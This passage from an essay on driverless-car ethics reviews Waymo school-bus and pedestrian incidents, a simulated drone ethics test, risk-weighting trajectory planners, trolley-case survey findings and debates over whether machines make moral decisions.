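This was partly a failure of perception, since the software didn't keep track of the person under the car. But a driver who also couldn't see under the car would have had good reason to stay still, because a pedestrian had been in front of the car a moment earlier, the car had hit something, and the pedestrian was no longer in view. As in Tempe, the software could have used what had just happened to make up for some of what it failed to recognise.

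Staying still isn't always right either. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* mentions a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, that stopped on a teenage passenger's foot in November 2025. The car stayed there until emergency workers arrived and lifted it. Rolling off might have helped the passenger or made the injury worse. A rule such as "pull over after a collision" or "don't move after a collision" works only if the car can tell what kind of collision it has had.

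### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around one. The next month the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, which it announced in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 similar cases. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove on.

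In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the incidents to a software change, not to a failure to recognise the buses. The cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus, but then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed them to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

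If Waymo's account is right, this is the clearest example of a failure that came after correct detection. The cars had detected the buses and were already yielding to them, but they misjudged whether they were in the way and ranked the duty to make way above the duty to stay put. Both duties are reasonable, and they don't conflict on most streets. Waymo changed the ranking in a software update that it finished installing on 17 November 2025, and it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

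The update didn't end the problem. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December. The school district had asked the company to stop operating when children were getting on and off buses, and a district spokesperson said Waymo refused. Whether or not the refusal was justified, it was an ethical decision that did not depend on what the cars could perceive.

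NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met a school bus picking up children in Austin just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt.

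This case is harder to classify. The car stopped and asked a remote worker the right question, whether this was a school bus with active signals, but it wouldn't have needed to ask if its software had been sure. The worker wrongly said no, so a human made the perceptual error. Letting that one answer settle the matter was a separate decision. Waiting for the bus's arms to fold would only have delayed an empty car, while driving on could have killed a child. Like Briggs's robot, which let its operator overrule its sensor, the car needed a way to determine when to rely on a person's answer. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't show how much probability the software assigned to that possibility, what the worker could see, or why the worker said no.

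Five other drivers also passed the same bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo moved off. But Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record of school bus violations was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse. Koopman calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and Waymo has said that its cars were better than human drivers to begin with.

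Koopman also warns against guessing the root cause before the NTSB finishes its investigation, but notes that this kind of problem is to be expected from a system trained end to end. The training data for such a system includes relatively few school buses, and a stop sign on a bus means something different from a stop sign on a post. A classifier could label both signs correctly without representing that difference in meaning.

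On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying a majority of the incidents happened after the remedy date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

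That is encouraging, but citations are an imperfect measure, partly because schools close for much of the summer. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see a violation. NHTSA hasn't yet established what caused the later incidents. The cause could be the same defect, new perceptual errors, more wrong answers from remote workers, or some mixture.

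### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl in a situation much like the invented one with the ball. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her with the right side of its front end, which suggests that she was almost across. She had minor injuries.

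According to Waymo, the car detected the child and slowed from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the braking figures are right, the car perceived and reacted well once the child was visible, which probably spared her a worse injury. But the comparison may leave out the most important question, which is whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly beside a line of cars outside a school. If Waymo used its model in the same way as Scanlon and colleagues, it gave the hypothetical driver the same initial speed as the car.

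A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed:

*17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9*

By Waymo's figures, the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had started braking at the same point from below about 15.9 mph. The outcome therefore depended on how fast the car was going before she appeared, as well as on how soon it detected her. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) away. This doesn't prove that 17 mph was too fast, since it's easy to pick a better speed in hindsight.

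NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) announced an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, all of which the car could in principle have detected. The published record doesn't show whether it detected them, when it first detected the girl, or whether it was going 17 mph out of caution or because it had just turned a corner. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

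### Freeways and the overall record

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The car that tried to get around the patrol cars presumably detected them as obstacles but may not have grasped that they were there to stop traffic. That is a guess, and the cars in the construction zone could have missed the signs or cones.

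Even so, Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Fortune also reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. NPR noted in 2025 that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. At that time, Waymo was reporting 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

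The 82% figure suggests that both IIHS's claim about perception and PAVE's claim about the cars were right. If better perception and permanent sobriety would prevent only about a third of crashes, much of Waymo's advantage probably comes from better decisions, such as obeying speed limits and leaving larger gaps. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. IIHS studied a national sample of crashes and imagined roads with no human drivers, while Waymo's cars drive among human drivers in certain cities and the company counts crashes with any injury. The inference still seems reasonable because the gap between a third and 82% is so wide, but the 82% figure doesn't show how much each part of the software contributes.

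Injury statistics also don't count wrong acts that hurt nobody. The school bus violations wouldn't affect Waymo's 82% figure, because no child was hit. A company could have an excellent injury record even if its software sometimes drove near children getting off a bus in a way that few people would accept from a human driver. But a handful of alarming incidents in hundreds of millions of miles doesn't show that the cars are dangerous, and it would be unfair to judge them only by those incidents when human drivers injure people so much more often.

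### A drone that classified well

Investigators can rarely separate seeing from acting cleanly in a road incident, because they can't rerun it with one part of the car changed. Researchers can do this in a simulator. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) describe a test of ethical performance for autonomous systems, which they developed with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. They tried it on a simulated drone whose military task was to search an area for targets, such as a mobile radar system, and report them.

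The researchers broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 specific things that a program could check in the simulator's logs. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the conditions of the test. For example, detecting a vehicle is harder in fog or from a great height. The drone either passes or fails each check. For any group of checks, the test then reports two numbers:

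*Score = the lowest difficulty among the checks that the drone passed*

*Confidence = checks passed ÷ checks attempted*

Suppose a drone faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all of them, its score is 30 and its confidence is 100%. If it fails only the easiest, its score rises to 50 but its confidence falls to 67%. Because a failure can raise the score, the score makes little sense without the confidence figure.

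Diller and colleagues generated 215 configurations of the simulated mission, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone did well at detecting objects and at classifying civilians and enemy personnel and vehicles, and it usually accomplished its mission. But even in the easier configurations, it had low confidence on the group of checks for holding back from marking a target when bystanders were near it, so it often marked targets it should have left unmarked. The researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

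The drone's design makes this result unsurprising. It went to the reported location, flew back and forth over the area, and marked a target once it met the conditions listed in the paper, which were high confidence in the detection, several sightings from different angles, and the same label in consecutive frames. These conditions all concern whether the drone has identified the target correctly, not who is standing next to the target.

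The test can also replace the drone's vision with perfect detections from the simulator. If the drone still marked targets beside bystanders, that would be a direct counterexample to the strict sufficiency thesis, at least for anyone who agrees that marking them was wrong. However, the test covered only one simple agent in one type of mission, and an engineer might fix much of the problem by requiring targets to be a minimum distance from bystanders before the drone marks them. The result shows that a machine can be good at telling people apart without being good at taking them into account, but it doesn't show that the second ability is hard to build.

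## Risk spread over many encounters

Someone would have to choose the drone's minimum distance from bystanders, and this policy would apply on every mission. Driverless cars follow many such policies, and the effects of one may be visible only across many encounters. Suppose a company sets its cars to drive 20 centimetres closer to the cycle lane, which gives passengers slightly more room from oncoming traffic. As with the speed past parked vans, the extra risk could be tiny in each encounter and still lead to injuries across a whole fleet. The setting would also shift risk from passengers to cyclists every time, whereas human drivers vary in how much room they leave cyclists.

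Nobody could detect this unfairness by examining one trip, and even a long record might not show it. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites a calculation that automated cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that they have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. A small shift of risk from one group to another would probably take even longer to detect. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers in a neural network, and that only long-term crash trends would reveal it.

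### Goodall's argument

Goodall expected critics to say that better sensors and software would eventually prevent all crashes, so that nobody would need to study the ethics of crashing. The reply goes roughly as follows:

1. Even a car that works perfectly will sometimes crash.
2. In some of those crashes the car can affect who gets hurt and how badly, so its decision has a moral side.
3. So better sensors and algorithms won't remove the need for ethics in driving software.

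The first premise is close to certain. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every possible path ends in a crash, and a car can end up in one even if it has made no driving error. In Goodall's example, a car is waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on every side when a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even with complete information about the scene, the car could have nowhere to go. Driving very slowly would prevent some crashes, but not this one. Waymo's cars still crash, although they injure people much less often than human drivers do.

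But the car at the light has almost no choice to make, so the second premise needs a different example. Goodall describes a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate crash for both. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swerves back but probably leads to a severe one. A simple program would pick the path with the lowest expected severity, calculated from severities and probabilities like the expected cost of a label.

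Better sensors make estimates of the probability of each harm more accurate, but somebody still has to decide how severe each harm is, including how a death compares with several broken legs, or the passenger's injuries with those of people on the bus.

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) doubts that a car will often have to choose between its passenger's life and a pedestrian's. If a crash is unavoidable because the car's systems have failed, the car probably can't choose where to go either. If the car works and a pedestrian suddenly appears, the car can choose at low speed, but hitting a wall would only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car may not have time to steer. Himmelreich presents this as a worry and accepts that it depends on engineering facts.

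The objection applies mainly to cases where the harms are equal and certain. In the bridge case, the harms are unequal and uncertain, and the car still has to take one of the three paths. The second premise therefore seems true, though such crashes may be rare.

The conclusion follows if "the need for ethics" means that somebody has to make a moral choice. But it doesn't follow that the car itself must reason about morality. Goodall points out that programmers write a car's crash logic months or years ahead, so the choice could be entirely theirs.

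Better sensing could even add moral choices that a car with poorer sensors wouldn't face. Goodall cites statistics on crashes between identical vehicles in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that could recognise faces and that minimised expected deaths would steer towards the younger driver. It would also hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. This might reduce the expected harm in a single crash, but as a policy it would penalise people for wearing helmets and might discourage them from doing so.

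### Risk in the planner

Crashes are only the most visible part of the problem, since a car also divides risk between people when it changes lanes or passes a bicycle and nothing goes wrong. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that makes this division explicit. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each one creates for each road user:

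*Risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens*

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users may go. Harm is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers based on the chance of a serious injury, using American crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

*Change in A's speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × the speed at which they collide*

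If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94% of the change in speed and the car about 6%. The model also accounts for which part of the vehicle is hit and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It omits age and sex by design.

The planner then checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. A path above the limit is allowed only if there is no better alternative. For example, the car has to stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. Among the acceptable paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, lost time and discomfort. The cost of risk has four parts:

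- Total risk is the average risk to everyone involved.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- The worst-off part is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility is a discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

Each part has a weight, except that responsibility shares the weight for total risk. (For the discount to work as intended, it must also be divided by the number of road users, as the total is. The printed formula leaves this out.)

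Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which didn't consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The planner's own car faced about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced significantly less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision does them more harm.

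The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, perhaps because there were few crashes. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility discount out of the test.

They gave the other parts equal weights, purely as an example, and think that society should settle the real ones. Equal weights aren't neutral, though. The worst-off part ignores probability, so it can be far larger than the others and have much more influence with the same weight. (The planner has a further setting that can shrink it.)

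The planner's most troubling feature is its responsibility discount, which gives somewhat less weight to the safety of people who break traffic rules. It would probably apply to a child who runs into the road after a ball. The researchers never let the discount reach 100%, and they acknowledge the difference between a careless pedestrian and one running for their life. But applying that distinction would require information about why someone was running, which cameras may not capture.

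### How much room to give a cyclist

In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car is about to pass a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car has perfect perception, so it correctly identifies every object and its exact position and speed. It can't detect whether the cyclist will wobble or the lorry will drift, because neither has happened yet. The car can leave the cyclist 1 metre or 1.5 metres, but the wider gap takes it closer to the lorry.

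Suppose harm is 0.4 for the cyclist, whom the car would clip from behind, and 0.8 for the passenger, whose car would hit the lorry nearly head-on. The lorry driver's risk is small enough to ignore. The table shows collisions per 100 million passes, multiplied by harm.

| Gap | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 20 × 0.4 = 8.0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
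| 1.5 metres | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

If only total risk counts, the car leaves 1 metre, because the total is 4.4 for that gap and 4.8 for 1.5 metres. If total risk and inequality each get a weight of one half, the weighted sums are 5.8 for 1 metre and 3.2 for 1.5 metres, so the car leaves 1.5 metres. The worst-off part is the same for both gaps, and nobody has broken a rule. The car perceives the same things either way, and only the weights differ.

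In any one pass, the choice changes each person's risk by a few in 100 million. Harm here is roughly the chance of a serious injury, so if the fleet makes 500 million such passes a year, the 1-metre policy would result in about 40 serious injuries to cyclists and 4 to passengers each year. The 1.5-metre policy would result in about 20 to cyclists and 28 to passengers, which is a more equal division but four more injuries in total.

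Someone who cares only about the total should prefer 1 metre. But the passengers chose to travel by car, and they benefit from the overtaking while the cyclists do not. That seems a good reason to put more of the risk on the passengers, though perhaps not if doing so raises the total too much.

The car could also wait for the lorry to go by. If this took ten seconds and removed nearly all the risk, 500 million waits would add up to about 158 years of delay. Compared with the 1-metre policy, that is about three and a half years of waiting for each serious injury avoided, spread over ten-second delays that passengers would barely notice. Most people would probably say the car should wait. A maximum acceptable risk of 5 in 100 million would require it to wait, because each gap puts somebody above that limit.

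But such a limit applies to only one manoeuvre at a time. If the fleet grew tenfold, it could injure ten times as many people without exceeding the limit. The inequality part has a similar weakness, because it compares people only within one scene. Someone who cycles to work on a busy road may bear a fair share of the risk each time a vehicle passes and still accumulate far more risk over a year than any passenger. To be fair overall, a planner would need data or assumptions about each group's other encounters.

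### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the 2022 planner for calculating every risk from its own car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes another vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in. The manoeuvre may look safe to a system that can see both vehicles, but the other driver didn't know the car was there. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate each risk twice, once from each vehicle's point of view. They also mention an objection by the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict.

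One study compared three kinds of planner in 683 simulated scenarios. The egoistic planner considered only the risk to its own car, the altruistic planner considered only the risk to other road users, and the collective planner averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner accepted 7.5 to 8.7% more risk for its own car and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it put its own car in so much danger.

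At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited. The collective car merged into a small gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do, and otherwise waited for a larger one.

These results suggest that a car can often protect others by making a modest sacrifice. But the other vehicles didn't react to the car, and their drivers' level of uncertainty was chosen rather than estimated, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. T-junctions made up 547 of the 683 scenarios. Even a perfect version of the method would not explain why the two sides should count equally, as averaging them assumes.

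### Trolley cases and everyday driving

Public debate about driverless cars has concentrated on trolley cases, in which somebody must choose between two actions that will certainly harm different people. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's original example, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five people and towards one. Basl and Behrends note in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident scenarios have dominated public and academic discussion and drawn attention away from questions such as who is responsible for a crash.

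The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, adapted trolley cases to cars. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that the survey collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Respondents strongly preferred to save the larger group and tended to favour the young, people of high social status and people who obeyed the traffic rules.

The survey forced people to choose a side, which seems to have strongly affected their answers. In a much smaller study that also let people choose to treat both sides equally, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Paulo and Kirchmair, who defend the use of trolley cases in a 2025 book, write that 81.6% still chose to save the larger group. But Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that 81.6% appear to have preferred equal treatment, while 17.9% preferred to save more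 lives. If Hölzer is right, the best-known finding about public opinion on these cars depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

Paulo and Kirchmair give a reasonable defence of trolley cases as such. Real crashes involve so many factors that it is hard to tell which one a person is responding to, while a simple case isolates one moral question as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. They want regulators to weigh public opinion against moral theories and use human rights as a tie-breaker, which would rule out favouring the young, for example. They don't propose that engineers copy survey results into software.

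Himmelreich accepts that trolley cases are useful for teaching and for revealing a conflict in what people want. Many people approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save others, but wouldn't ride in one. He also rejects the common complaint that trolley cases are too rare to matter, because with enough driving they will certainly happen, and the software will respond in some way.

But the same reasoning makes everyday driving matter more. A fleet will eventually face a choice that arises once in a billion miles, but it will first face choices about pedestrian crossings or left turns millions of times. Himmelreich also thinks trolley cases lead people to ask what they personally would do, when the question is what rules a society of people who disagree should adopt. In an article for general readers, he calls extreme situations a distraction from these questions.

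The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A European Commission expert group treats dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk, and the cyclist example resembles a trolley case with very small probabilities. The disagreement is partly about whether people's answers to dilemmas also apply to small risks. Someone may think it wrong to kill one person to save five but acceptable to add a tiny risk for everyone on a road in exchange for shorter journeys. If so, 40 million answers about certain deaths can't be used to infer how much room people would want a car to leave a cyclist.

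Hölzer's more practical answer to trolley cases is that the car should brake. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other drivers may react unpredictably and the car may lose control if it leaves the road. Current systems also can't always detect how many people are in each group. Braking seems a sensible default for emergencies, at least until cars can predict the results of swerving much better. It doesn't help in the cyclist case, where there is no emergency and the car still has to take some position in the lane.

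### Whether a machine makes ethical decisions

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) object to calling any of this software ethical. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, they argue that machines make no ethical decisions, because they run calculations on symbols that mean nothing to them. A computer that uses the label "cat" does not know what a cat is, and it cannot compute a value such as dignity. On this view, the ethics is in how people design the machine and interpret what it does.

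They illustrate this with an imaginary coffee machine that needs no coins or buttons. Its program determines whether each person who stands in front of it gets a cup. Suppose someone notices that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its behaviour is discriminatory, and its designers ought to change the program.

The example works whether or not they are right about meaning. It also shows how unfairness can belong to a set of encounters. An old woman who is refused coffee has no evidence of discrimination, because the machine turns some people away anyway. Somebody would have to compare many customers to find that evidence.

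Evans and colleagues distinguish structural ethics, which covers matters such as privacy and transparency in design, from tactical ethics, which deals with competing claims on what the machine does next. They think normal driving needs only structural ethics, because a car can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. Tactical ethics becomes necessary when a crash is inevitable or a risky manoeuvre sets the passenger's safety against someone else's. For those cases, they propose that experts decide in advance whose claims are stronger, so that the car behaves as if it were a moral agent without being one.

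However, the line between normal and risky driving is hard to draw. In the cyclist example, the car satisfies both claims in nearly every pass, because nobody gets hurt. Over 500 million passes, it can't satisfy both, and each way of passing injures a different mix of people.

### Safe and lawful machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think that engineers should stop trying to build moral reasoning into machines and build safe ones. Lawn mowers and lift doors can injure people, and manufacturers responded with guards and sensors, without asking the lift to think about right and wrong. A machine can also be in a morally charged place without having a moral role. A care home that uses a therapy dog wants it to be gentle and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They propose a moratorium on selling robots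 that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

A related view is that we need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", not full ethical agents. In *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, Martinho and colleagues asked scholars to rank this and 44 other statements from −5 to +5, and found five typical patterns of opinion. The statement ranked +3 and +4 in two of the patterns and −2 or −3 in the other three. Another statement, that safety features, certification and limits on where machines operate are enough to prevent harm to humans, had a negative rank in all five. The scholars had to spread their answers across the scale, so a low rank may mean only that they agreed with other statements more.

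Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are probably right that a car doesn't need to reason about morality to pass a cyclist properly. But the choice between passing at 1 metre and at 1.5 metres makes one person safer and another less safe, and aiming for safety doesn't settle which to prefer. A guard on a lawn mower, by contrast, makes it safer for everyone, so nobody has to decide whose safety matters more. The therapy dog also behaves well because a trainer decided what it may and may not do around frail people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics can't be reduced to safety, so designers still have to answer moral questions even if the machine doesn't.

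The law settles some of these questions. As Hölzer explains, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, lets a car swerve to avoid a crash only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for both the occupants and other road users, doesn't cause a collision with anyone else in the car's path, and doesn't force another driver into unmanageable braking. Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. A car that obeyed the German rule couldn't steer towards the younger driver, however well it recognised faces.

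Legislators and regulators have already made the moral judgements in these rules, so a lawful car would act on them without making any of its own. But the rules Hölzer describes are about imminent crashes and don't specify how to divide small risks in ordinary traffic, so a selfish planner and an equal one could both obey them. A legislature could specify part of this by requiring cars to leave every cyclist 1.5 metres, or to wait when there isn't room. It would then have decided how to share the risk between cyclists and passengers, and the car would only have to measure the distance.
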